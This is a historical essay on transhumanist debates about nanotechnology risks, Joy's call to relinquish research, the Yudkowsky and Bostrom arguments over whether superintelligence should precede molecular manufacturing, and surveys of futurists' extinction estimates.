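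He concluded that people who watched carefully could detect an outbreak early and stop it. Early detection seems more plausible than stopping the outbreak, which would require defences as sophisticated as the replicators, prepared in advance. Freitas and Merkle later acknowledged that this would take significant effort. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who wanted humanity to give up nanotechnology altogether, objected that such defences looked too dangerous to use.

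Freitas thought the greatest danger in the near term might be a less ambitious replicator, such as one that consumed only tyre rubber and asphalt. But he considered an accident very unlikely, because a machine that could digest every kind of living thing would take long, deliberate work to build.

In June 2004 Drexler published a similar conclusion in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", written with Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The paper argued that manufacturers have no use for free-living replicators, because it is simpler to put many tiny arms in one factory and feed them purified chemicals. The publisher's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), compares an arm taken out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. The factory could still build another, so production could keep doubling, but it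 would be about as mobile as a desktop printer.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler said he had outlined the worst case in 1986 because he feared people would be too taken with nanotechnology's benefits to think about its risks. Instead, they became fixated on swarms of nanobugs. He wished he had chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo", and thought "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention.

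The 2004 paper's argument leaves no commercial reason to build a replicator, but people have other reasons. In their chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Phoenix and Mike Treder allowed that someone might release one as a weapon or "simply as a hobby". But they thought it would work less well for most military purposes than a weapon that does not copy itself.

### An arms race with nanofactories

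Phoenix and Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002. According to KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003), the Center's April 2003 list of eleven risks still included grey goo, but also an unstable arms race and weapons that would be small, cheap and very numerous. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already raised the danger of war in 1997, when he argued in a Foresight Institute conference paper that, if assemblers were feasible, reliance on national military strength put the world "on a course toward the next world war".

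By 2008 Phoenix and Treder were thinking about nanofactories, machines of a kilogram or more that would make their own weight in products within hours. A nanofactory could make another nanofactory, so the machines would soon cost little more than raw materials and energy. Phoenix had estimated the energy at about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, which would cost $20 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

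Some of the products would be weapons. Phoenix and Treder described an unmanned plane that releases thousands of tiny planes, which search for targets together. They thought a briefcase of such devices might kill a large percentage of the people in a stadium. They admitted that nobody seemed to have published a detailed study of these weapons. They also expected software to hold development back, because adding a motor to a drawing is much easier than controlling one in a real robot.

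During the Cold War, each superpower refrained from attacking because it expected the other to destroy it in return. Phoenix and Treder doubted that this kind of deterrence would work with nanofactories. Many countries could join a nanofactory arms race, whereas the Cold War had two main players. Developing nuclear weapons takes years of expensive work that others can track, but someone could smuggle a starter nanofactory more easily than a stick of gum and use it to build larger ones. The balance of power might also shift so fast that nobody knew how strong their rivals were.

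Fast copying helps explain the temptation to strike first. Suppose a nanofactory can copy itself in 15 hours, a figure from one of Phoenix's designs. A country that starts ten days before its rival is 16 doublings ahead, so it has about 65,000 times as many factories. It keeps that lead only until it runs short of materials or power, and then the rival starts to catch up. The first country's leaders might think they had a few weeks to disarm everyone else. Rivals who guessed this might attack before the lead grew.

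Phoenix and Treder also thought nanofactories would weaken some of the usual reasons for peace. Countries that could make nearly everything at home would need to trade less. They would lose less by destroying what they conquered if they could rebuild it cheaply, and fewer of their soldiers would die if they sent robots to fight. In IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder added that turmoil inside countries could turn violent, for example in China if foreigners stopped buying its manufactured goods.

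A temporary lead does not always end in war. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. But it had few bombs for much of that time, and many American officials expected the monopoly to last longer.

Phoenix and Treder made a reasonable case that nanofactories would make war more likely. They gave much less reason to think that the war would kill everyone, since a victor who wanted to rule the world would need people to survive. At the Oxford conference, Treder also warned of a world dictatorship that could enslave everyone. Such a dictatorship would count as an existential risk if it lasted forever, but it is a different outcome from extinction and needs its own argument.

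### Anissimov's version

Michael Anissimov, who began advocacy work for the Singularity Institute in 2004, wrote a more alarming account for the Lifeboat Foundation. In *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, he called nanofactories "thousands of times more dangerous than nuclear weapons". He told people who hoped to live for centuries that preventing existential disasters could add more to their expected lifespan than tackling ageing. He named two such disasters, superintelligence and nanotechnological arms races.

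He asked readers to imagine a 10-kilogram nanofactory completed on 1 January 2020. If it and its descendants do nothing but copy themselves every 15 hours, there are 200 million of them by 19 January, enough for most American households. Each then makes 4 kilograms of diamond-like material every three hours, for a combined output of 2.3 billion tonnes a year.

Anissimov conceded that early nanofactories would probably need a lot of power and that this would delay the explosion, but he understated the problem. At Phoenix's 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, each tabletop machine would draw about 270 kilowatts, as much as two hundred American homes. All 200 million would use about seventeen times as much electricity as the world generated in 2020. The nanofactories might build their own solar panels, as Phoenix and Treder proposed, but finding space for the panels and connecting them would take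 longer than 18 days.

According to Anissimov, anyone with an unrestricted nanofactory, a few million dollars' worth of engineering and a couple of months could produce an arsenal. It might include rifles that fire at ten times the speed of sound, millions of missiles, and equipment that enriches enough uranium for bombs in days. These claims may be unreliable, since he also thought a diamond car could weigh a hundredth of an ounce.

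He wanted a central authority to approve every design before a nanofactory could make it, and wrote that people would have to discard the "libertarian dream" of minimal government. These views differed sharply from the politics of the Extropians. He would have preferred to hold the technology back, but thought international research and investment had already made this impossible.

In *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology* (2004), Anissimov explained how nanotechnology could cause an AI disaster. He assumed that 10¹⁷ operations a second was enough computing power to surpass a human brain, and thought that even a primitive nanocomputer could supply it while fitting in a shirt pocket and running on ten watts. He thought a computer the size of a building could surpass all of humanity. With so much computing power, programmers could blindly try vast numbers of AI designs until something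 worked. They might end up with a superintelligence whose goals nobody had designed to be benevolent.

If he was right, nanotechnology would be dangerous even if nobody used it to make weapons. But the risk he described comes from cheap computing, which does not have to come from nanofactories. Conventional supercomputers had reached 10¹⁷ operations a second by 2018, though they filled large rooms and used megawatts of power.

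The rest of his list was uneven. He worried that miners might set off supervolcanoes, that people might inject animals with self-copying nanomachines and release a "green goo" of supercharged wildlife, and that swarms of runaway miners might consume the asteroids. He thought only a kind superintelligence could cope with all of this.

### Would the machines work?

These dangers all depend on molecular manufacturing being possible, and some prominent scientists thought it was not. The best known was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article for *Scientific American*, he made two objections. A machine would have to hold several atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that has bonded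 to a finger may not come off.

Drexler replied in an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange in December 2003. He said he had never proposed fingers of this kind. His machines would carry reactive molecules to the right position, where they would react through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) already do precise chemistry without fingers.

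Smalley used the comparison against Drexler, saying that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. He asked what would do the chemistry in Drexler's dry machines. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices could replace the water by bringing the right molecules together. Smalley thought this was fantasy. He said that pushing two molecules together would no more make them react correctly than pushing a boy and a girl together would make them fall in love. He also accused Drexler of scaring children with stories about self-replicating robots.

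Neither Smalley nor Drexler settled the matter. Smalley's original objections did not apply to Drexler's design, which did not use the fingers he criticized. But enzymes prove only that precise chemistry is possible with suitable molecules and surroundings, and Drexler could not point to a machine that did the same with diamond. The quarrel was partly about reputations. In 2004 Drexler complained that efforts to separate other nanotechnology research from grey goo had led scientists to deny his original ideas.

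Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, made a more careful objection. He accepted that complicated machines can work at the nanoscale, because every living cell is full of them. But they do not work like shrunken factories. At that size, water is as thick as treacle, its molecules knock everything about, and surfaces stick together. Living machinery uses these conditions. Its floppy molecules change shape as they are jostled and find their partners by drifting into them, whereas the same forces would hinder rigid gears and rods.

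One solution is to keep the machinery in a sealed vacuum, as Drexler did in his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2015), he stressed that people should distinguish the capabilities in that book from those in *Engines of Creation*. A vacuum removes the water, but heat still makes every part vibrate. The typical displacement is √(*k*ᴮ*T*/*s*), where *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *s* is the stiffness of the part. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, this is about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm could in principle reach the right one. An arm a hundred times less stiff would typically be displaced by 0.2 nanometres and often miss.

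In 2008, Jones and Anissimov argued about this in the comments on *Coming soon (or not)*, a post on Jones's blog, Soft Machines. Anissimov pointed out that nobody planned to put assemblers inside the human body, and that nanofactories elsewhere would build tougher robots for medical work. Jones knew this, but replied that the robots' power supplies, sensors and computers would still use the same mechanical design, which he thought was wrong for the warm, wet conditions inside the body. He expected medical nanorobots of some sort, but ones that worked on different principles.

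Anissimov also argued that a factory making solar cells with almost no labour would pay for itself even if it needed a high vacuum and liquid helium, though he thought it would more likely use liquid nitrogen. Jones answered that liquid nitrogen would only halve the vibration. This follows from the formula, because nitrogen boils at 77 degrees above absolute zero, about a quarter of room temperature on the same scale. Industry did use high vacuum and liquid helium, but Jones called them "very, very painful and expensive" and could not immediately think of a process that needed both.

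This dispute also affects how dangerous the technology would be. A factory that needs liquid helium and a high vacuum would be too big to smuggle in a pocket. It might be as easy to monitor as a uranium plant, and the arms race would then be more like the nuclear one, which humanity has so far survived.

### Where molecular manufacturing stands

As of late 2026, nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory. Anissimov expected people to know enough to build one by 2020, and possibly by 2010. In KurzweilAI's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix thought the technology might take only ten years, and had "very little doubt" that it would arrive within three decades, or by 2033.

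Researchers have achieved parts of what Drexler described, but only separately. In 1989 two IBM physicists used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, one atom at a time, in a vacuum a few degrees above absolute zero. In 2016 three chemists won a Nobel Prize for designing molecular machines, including tiny motors. The next year a team at the University of Manchester reported a molecule with a movable arm that could build any of four versions of a product. It works in solution, and chemists operate it by adding ingredients in the right order, so it is closer to Jones's idea of nanotechnology than to Drexler's. None of these devices can read a long set of instructions and build something as complicated as itself.

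The missed dates do not prove that Smalley was right, because few laboratories have seriously tried to build Drexler's kind of machine. A short review by Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether such a machine is feasible, or on how or when it would be developed. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, an essay from the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good), expected a long period of development with clear warning signs. It estimated very roughly that two or three people should be spending at least half their time on the subject within three years.

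## Which technology did they want to come first, and why?

Singularitarians wanted Friendly AI to arrive before molecular nanotechnology. They thought a superintelligence with good goals could protect people from nanoweapons, whereas surviving nanotechnology would do little to make a later AI safe. In 2000, Bill Joy, who feared both technologies, instead asked everybody to stop working on them, and he reached a much larger audience than the Singularitarians had.

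### Joy's case for giving up the research

Joy, the Sun Microsystems co-founder, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in autumn 1998 and heard him predict that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, and the conversation bothered him for more than a year. In his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might end the human species.

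Building a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large, well-guarded plants. Joy thought the newer technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could misuse them. Their products could also copy themselves, while a bomb goes off only once. He thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and that computers would be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030.

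Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He had considered two ways of living with the danger instead. People could spread into space, but most would be left behind, and those who went might take the danger with them. Or they could build defences, such as the nanotechnological immune system for the living world that Drexler had proposed, but Joy feared that such a system might attack the living world, as a faulty immune system attacks the body.

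Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. The United States had realised that these weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would arm its enemies. He admitted that his proposal would be harder to enforce. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would need access to trade secrets, and people would lose some privacy. He also wanted scientists to swear an ethical oath and report colleagues who broke it.

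Joy's example is less encouraging than he made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then, for about twenty years, secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. The American decision may still have been wise.

Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000), arguing that these technologies were inevitable and recommending ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The Singularitarians agreed that nobody could stop the technologies, but they had little faith in oversight.

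### Why the Singularitarians opposed bans

Yudkowsky answers this under Nonsuppression in the *Singularitarian Principles*, which first appeared three months before Joy's essay, though he later revised them. He believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to "a planetwide and very short war", so he asked himself why he did not try to delay it.

His practical reason, which he also gave against any long delay, was that rogue states and terrorists would carry on with the work. He compared a ban to refusing to develop nuclear weapons in the Second World War, which could have handed victory to Hitler. Joy drew a different lesson from the same history, pointing out that the physicists kept building the bomb after Germany surrendered, when their original reason for building it had gone. Germany had never come close to a bomb. The Allies could not have known this at the start, but people who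 believe they are in a race can badly overestimate their rivals.

Yudkowsky also worried about a civil war among technologists. For anyone who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably someone who loved nanotechnology and thought AI would exterminate humanity. If each tried to sabotage the other, people with less foresight would end up in charge of both technologies. This is a reason for enthusiasts not to sabotage one another, but it has no bearing on whether either technology is safe.

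He also expected fear of one technology to spread to others. He predicted that asking Congress for a Nanotechnology Safety Act would produce a Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill that covered AI and everything else, and he compared this to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. Governments have not usually behaved this way. They have strictly controlled nuclear materials since the 1940s, but left software almost alone for most of that time.

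His last reason was ethical. He did not trust himself, or anyone else of merely human intelligence, to decide which technologies other people should be allowed to develop. He thought steering the future by suppressing technologies was like steering a car by shooting out its tyres. Nanotechnology might also be necessary for building the hardware an AI would run on.

Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions. A Singularitarian could fight any project that deliberately acted against her own, and governments could try to stop dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed. The second exception is large, because a nanofactory that can build another nanofactory spreads very easily, and stopping that spread would take much the same inspections, secrecy and threats as a ban on developing it.

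### What would a delay do?

Some transhumanists agreed with Joy. In April 2001 Eugene Leitl, a member of the Extropians' mailing list, called him "right on the money" about AI and compared the people who wanted to build it to parents who let their children play Russian roulette. He wanted to "just hold the horses until we're ready" and did not insist on giving AI up forever.

Yudkowsky answered with invented numbers. Suppose we can either accept a 20% risk of extinction, or try something that has a 1% chance of eliminating it and a 99% chance of raising it to 60%. Trying is a terrible idea because it raises the average risk to 59.4%. He thought Joy would try anyway, because someone who cannot tolerate any risk of extinction sees 20% and 60% as equally bad.

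This was unfair to Joy, who had given reasons to think relinquishment might work. The conclusion also depends heavily on how much a failed ban raises the risk. If it raises the risk to 60%, the ban is worth trying only when it has more than a two-thirds chance of success. If it raises the risk only to 25%, a chance of just over one in five is enough. Neither Yudkowsky nor Joy had evidence to show whether the figure was 60% or lower.

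Yudkowsky had explained in *Creating Friendly AI* how slowing down increased the risk, and he told Leitl that he would change his mind only if someone explained in as much detail how it reduced the risk. He argued that as computers improve, building an AI takes less cleverness, until any good hacker could do it, or somebody could do it by accident. But making the AI friendly would take as much understanding as before, so waiting would help careless builders more than careful ones. He thought that with that much computing power, humanity might survive ten leading AI projects, but not a hundred.

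Yudkowsky was right that faster chips do not give anyone the knowledge to make an AI friendly, but people can gain that knowledge during a delay. If they learn quickly enough, the delay makes everyone safer, even as more people become able to build an AI. The argument therefore depends on whether safety knowledge or cheap computing would advance faster, and Yudkowsky gave no estimate for either. By the end of 2002 he had stopped preparing to write code because he needed more time for the theory, which was close to what Leitl had asked for.

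### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry mainly because he expected nanotechnology soon. In *Major Technologies*, a message he posted in January 1999, he predicted that nanotechnology's first applications would be "entirely destructive". He thought well-meaning researchers would publish their results and someone would turn the Earth into grey goo. He argued that as soon as nanotechnology could produce a computer able to run a seed AI, people would have to attempt the Singularity "before anything can go wrong". In a follow-up, he quoted another list member, Billy Brown, who assured him that the people at the Foresight Institute had thought carefully about how to avoid such a disaster.

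By that August the discussion was more about weapons. A contributor to the thread *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* worried about nanoweapons rather than goo, citing "Yudkowsky's Fourth Threat", a rule that people always use technologies with military potential. The contributor conceded that a hostile superintelligence would be far more powerful than any nanoweapon, but saw little difference between vaporising the planet and burning it to charcoal.

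The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes another early message, in which Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. His most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, and he expected a nanotechnology war before 2015. On his most optimistic schedule the AI might arrive in 2006, but the war could start as early as 2003. He said he was "not being picky" about what kind of Singularity he would accept because the war came before the AI on both schedules.

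In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed finishing a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He gave these dates as the probable deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived, not as the most likely dates of completion.

Yudkowsky's deadline was wrong, since nobody has built an assembler even now. If he had managed to launch an AI in 2010 without being picky about it, he would have risked everyone's life to escape a war that was not about to happen. The deadline was tight enough to persuade people to skip precautions, which is when a false deadline does the most harm.

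### Bostrom's order of arrival

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) developed a more careful version of the argument. He treated existential risks as a single class because they share features that make ordinary caution useless. People learned to deal with fires, epidemics and car accidents through trial and error, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. Reducing the risk also benefits every country, including those that don't pay, so each has a reason to let others pay. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion.

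He ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability, and offered the list as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, and a grey goo accident was sixth.

Bostrom thought nanotechnology was more likely than superintelligence to wipe out humanity, but he still wanted superintelligence to arrive first. His reason was a policy he called differential technological development, which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He thought a ban on anything feasible and profitable would probably fail, and with self-copying machines a single failure could be fatal. But people might still have some control over the order in which technologies arrived. For example, they could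 develop vaccines before biological weapons, or defences against nanoweapons before many countries had the weapons.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Bostrom was willing to slow a technology down by force. He imagined a case in which a laboratory had built the first assembler, designs for deadly replicators were already on the internet, and no defence existed. If a country still refused controls after every effort at persuasion, he thought other countries should be ready to attack it. Yudkowsky might have counted such an attack as stopping proliferation, which shows how broad his exception could be.

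Bostrom thought superintelligence was worth having early because it could help with many other dangers. It could advise governments and shorten the period in which people had nanoweapons but no defence against them. If human researchers would need five years to develop a defence, a superintelligence working a hundred times as fast would need 18 days.

That would not help much if the attackers also had a superintelligence. The argument works only if the defenders have a large lead or one superintelligence is strong enough to police everyone. Hanson rejected this picture of a single winner. If many people had powerful AIs at about the same time, some might use them to design the very nanoweapons that AI was supposed to protect against.

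Bostrom noted one possible exception to his order. It might be better for nanotechnology to come first if people thought uploading human minds was a safer way to reach superintelligence than programming an AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk in any case. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it may remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it and then still face the whole danger from superintelligence. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise the overall risk.

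### A worked example

The argument is easier to test with numbers. The ones below are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose nanotechnology has a 30% chance of killing everyone and AI has a 40% chance. If neither affects the other, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whichever comes first. Now suppose a good superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5%. The chance of surviving both is still 42% if nanotechnology comes first, but it rises to 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%, if AI comes first.

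| What happens | Survive the first | Survive the second | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, then AI | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| AI, then nanotechnology | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Nanotechnology, then a safer AI (19% risk) | 70% | 81% | 57% |
| A rushed AI (56% risk), then nanotechnology | 44% | 95% | 42% |

The third row allows for people using the extra time to make AI safer. If the wait cuts the risk from AI to below about 19%, it becomes better to develop nanotechnology first. That would require cutting the risk by slightly more than half, so Bostrom's order can remain the better one even with a fair amount of progress on safety.

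Nanotechnology could also make AI more dangerous by providing cheap computing power, as Anissimov feared. If this raised the risk from AI to 50%, the chance of surviving with nanotechnology first would fall to 35%.

The example also depends on the claim that people will have to face AI eventually. If they could survive nanotechnology and then never build a superintelligence, their chance of survival would be 70%, higher than in any row of the table. Bostrom would not have counted this as a success, because he also classed a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster. Someone who thinks humanity could have a good future without superintelligence has much less reason to put AI first.

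Even if it is better for AI to come first, rushing to build it may be a mistake. As the last row shows, if rushing raises the risk from AI above about 56%, humanity would do better if the other technology came first.

Hurrying could also reduce humanity's overall chance of survival well before that point. Suppose AI has an even chance of arriving first if its builders take their time. The chance of survival is then halfway between 42% and 57%, or 49.5%. Suppose that hurrying raises the chance of AI arriving first to 80%, but also raises the risk from a rushed AI to 50%. If AI arrives first, the chance of survival is now 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. If it doesn't, its builders can stop rushing, and the chance is 42% as before. The overall chance falls to about 46%, even though AI first is still the better order.

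If people instead get the same 80% by slowing nanotechnology, and let the AI builders work carefully, the overall chance rises to 54%. The ordering argument is therefore at least as good a reason to delay nanotechnology as to speed up AI. Bostrom's policy allowed both, but Nonsuppression ruled out forcing a delay, so Yudkowsky could only try to speed up AI.

### The size of the future

Another reason the Singularitarians had for working on AI before almost anything else was the number of people who might one day live. Bostrom set out the argument in "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*.

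He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If each person lived for about a century, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settling the stars.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though the argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would probably last years or decades. One percentage point of a billion-year future is ten million years. From a utilitarian point of view, he argued, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

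According to the wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay, but later writers used the phrase for the loss if humanity went extinct. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the latter.

In one 2003 paper, Bostrom wanted superintelligence "as soon as possible", and in another he would have accepted an enormous delay. These positions are consistent if the only good reason to hurry is to reduce risk, for example by developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. That premise would rule out Worley's argument for hurrying, which was about saving people already alive.

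Much therefore depends on whether people who might never exist should count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Peter (2007), a blogger and stock market speculator, wrote that Bostrom's conclusion followed from most reasonable ethical systems that were not "completely selfish or very parochial". But a person can care about everyone alive, in every country, and still think that nobody is harmed by never being born. Bostrom had left the question open in 2002, noting that if a good future has to include the people now living, even a smooth transition eighty years away might count as an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead by then.

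Human extinction would also waste much less of the universe if other civilisations would fill it anyway. Peter thought people who had not considered the matter carefully might overestimate how much of the universe was already occupied. But the lack of any sign of other civilisations is a little worrying too, because if intelligent life is common and none of it has spread, something may usually prevent it from spreading. In the Principles, Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of any fate for an intelligent species that fitted the evidence.

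Surviving one danger also does not guarantee humanity a billion years. Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every century, forever. It can then expect to last about 100 centuries, or 10,000 years. One percentage point of that is 100 years, which is still worth a lot but is a hundred thousand times less than Bostrom's figure. His figure requires something that makes humanity almost permanently safe. The Singularitarians thought a friendly superintelligence would do this, so they saw the size of the future as a reason to work on AI in particular. For someone who doubts that any machine could keep people safe for a billion years, the future at stake is much smaller.

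Few people were working on the problem. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had done more work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks, and there were still very few Singularitarians at the end of the decade. A newcomer can expect to make more difference in a field of thirty people than in a field of thirty thousand, provided they have something useful to do. A field may be small because others have overlooked it or because nobody knows how to make progress in it.

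The size of the future and the shortage of researchers gave Singularitarians reasons to put preventing extinction ahead of more ordinary problems, a choice that other transhumanists criticised. Those reasons also applied to nanotechnology, because very few people were working on its dangers and the same future would be lost if nanoweapons killed everyone. To put AI ahead of nanotechnology, Singularitarians also had to believe that a friendly superintelligence would protect people from all other dangers, and that somebody could build one in time without making a fatal mistake.

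## How many futurists shared these fears?

Only a few dozen people were committed Singularitarians, but some of their fears had spread further. In surveys from 2004 to 2013, many futurists expected sudden, drastic change, and some thought AI might well kill everyone. AI did not clearly rank first among the dangers in any of these surveys, even on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's readers gathered.

Respondents selected themselves, so the percentages do not represent transhumanists in general. The questions also differed widely, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between the results.

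| Year | Who answered | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | More than 1,100 WTA members | 94% thought it better to embrace new technology than to try to ban it |
| 2007 | WTA members | Almost a third expected "abrupt, cataclysmic" social change by 2040 |
| 2008 | People at the Oxford conference on global catastrophes | Median chance of human extinction by 2100: 5% from AI, 5% from nanotechnology weapons, 19% overall |
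| 2009 | 166 LessWrong readers | Median chance of a catastrophe killing over 90% of humanity by 2100: 20% |
| 2011 | 1,090 LessWrong readers | Likeliest such catastrophe: an engineered pandemic (17.8%), unfriendly AI (16.5%) |
| 2012 | 818 people, reached largely through social media | 56.5% predicted a Singularity, 3.7% human extinction within a century |
| 2013 | The audience of IEET | A third of the transhumanists were hostile or indifferent to Singularitarianism |

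### The Oxford conference

The most direct evidence is an informal poll of participants at the conference that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results. Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants for their best guess at the chance that various disasters would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100.

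The median estimates of extinction risk were highest for superintelligent AI and molecular nanotechnology weapons, at 5% each. All wars together came next at 4%, then an engineered pandemic at 2% and nuclear war at 1%. The median for a nanotechnology accident was only 0.5%, so the respondents had evidently stopped worrying much about grey goo, as Drexler had.

AI ranked much lower as a cause of smaller disasters. The median chance that it would kill at least a million people was 10%, compared with 25% for nanotechnology weapons, 30% for nuclear war and 60% for a natural pandemic. But respondents expected an AI disaster to be more severe than the others. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for a million deaths gives one in two for AI, one in five for nanotechnology weapons, one in thirty for nuclear war and one in 1,200 for a natural pandemic. The AI medians for a billion deaths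 and for extinction are both 5%, which would make sense if respondents thought any AI that could kill a billion people would kill everyone.

These ratios are rough, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on another. Still, they are what one would expect from people who thought humanity would get only one try with AI.

The participants had chosen to attend a four-day event on global catastrophes, run by people who studied them professionally, so they were probably more worried than most futurists. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted every answer as a dot but did not say how many people took part. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero.

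The blanks could change the median a lot. If 100 people return the form and 40 leave the AI question blank, the published median is the middle of the other 60 answers. If every blank meant zero, only ten of those 60 answers would be below the true median.

Sandberg and Bostrom also suspected two biases. People tend to give a higher total when someone breaks a danger down into a list, and they overrate whatever comes easily to mind, as the end of the world did at this conference. The medians are also not entirely consistent, since extinction through war of any kind got 4%, less than extinction through nanotechnology weapons alone. This makes sense only if people were thinking of terrorists or lone madmen using those weapons, or if they did not compare their answers.

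People who shared the fear disagreed about what to do. When Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants for advice to policymakers, some wanted governments to avoid funding AI, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human thinking. Others wanted crash programmes that would put these technologies in the right hands and use them against other dangers. Joy and the Singularitarians had disagreed in much the same way eight years earlier.

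### Members of the transhumanist movement

The WTA surveyed its members several times. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) described the 2004 and 2005 surveys, which more than 1,100 members answered, 45% of them in the United States. James Hughes, the sociologist who ran IEET, found the respondents very enthusiastic. 92% thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 78% would consider uploading if it were the only way to go on as a conscious person.

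The members were much closer to Yudkowsky than to Joy on banning technology. Ninety-four percent thought people were more likely to turn new technology to their advantage by being open to it than by trying to prohibit it.

None of the ten statements Hughes listed mentions a catastrophe, but this is not evidence that the members were unafraid. He was looking for beliefs that nearly all transhumanists shared, so that people could test whether they were transhumanists themselves, and a question that divided the members would not have helped with that.

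The WTA released its third survey on 15 January 2008. The next day, Jesse Reynolds, a critic of transhumanism at the Center for Genetics and Society, reported in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) that almost a third of the respondents predicted that new technologies would cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". He did not say how many members had answered. He concluded that a large minority seemed happy to promote technologies they expected to have terrible results.

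That depends on what the members understood by "cataclysmic". The word usually suggests a disaster, but it can also mean any violent upheaval. Someone who expected a superintelligence to end poverty and death within a week might well have agreed with the statement. The statement also does not mention AI.

The other result was that only 46% thought humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Reynolds took this to mean that most members expected serious conflict, though some of the other 54% may have been unsure. Reynolds also recalled the legal scholar George Annas's warning of "genetic genocide". Annas thought the most likely outcomes were that ordinary people would see posthumans as a threat and try to imprison or kill them, or that posthumans would see ordinary people as an inferior subspecies to enslave or slaughter. But a war between humans and posthumans is a different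 fear from Yudkowsky's, which is that a machine would kill both to use their atoms for something else.

In 2013 Hughes put almost the same statement to IEET's audience, with the date moved to 2050. Among supporters of Singularitarianism, 52% agreed, compared with 31% of everyone else (Hughes 2013, *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*). Since almost half the respondents were supporters, about 40% of the whole sample must have agreed. This looks like an increase from 2007, but the respondents and the deadline were both different.

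More surprisingly, 48% of supporters did not agree, even though this statement was more closely tied to support for Singularitarianism than any other in the survey. Hughes admitted that it was unclear what supporters meant by the Singularity, and added that they did not necessarily think it would be good. By then Mark Plus, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil had each used the word "Singularitarian" differently, so two people who ticked the same box might have meant almost opposite things.

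Almost half of the 2013 respondents supported both transhumanism and Singularitarianism to some extent. Another quarter, making up a third of the transhumanists, supported transhumanism but were hostile or indifferent to Singularitarianism. Some thought it was a religious belief in disguise.

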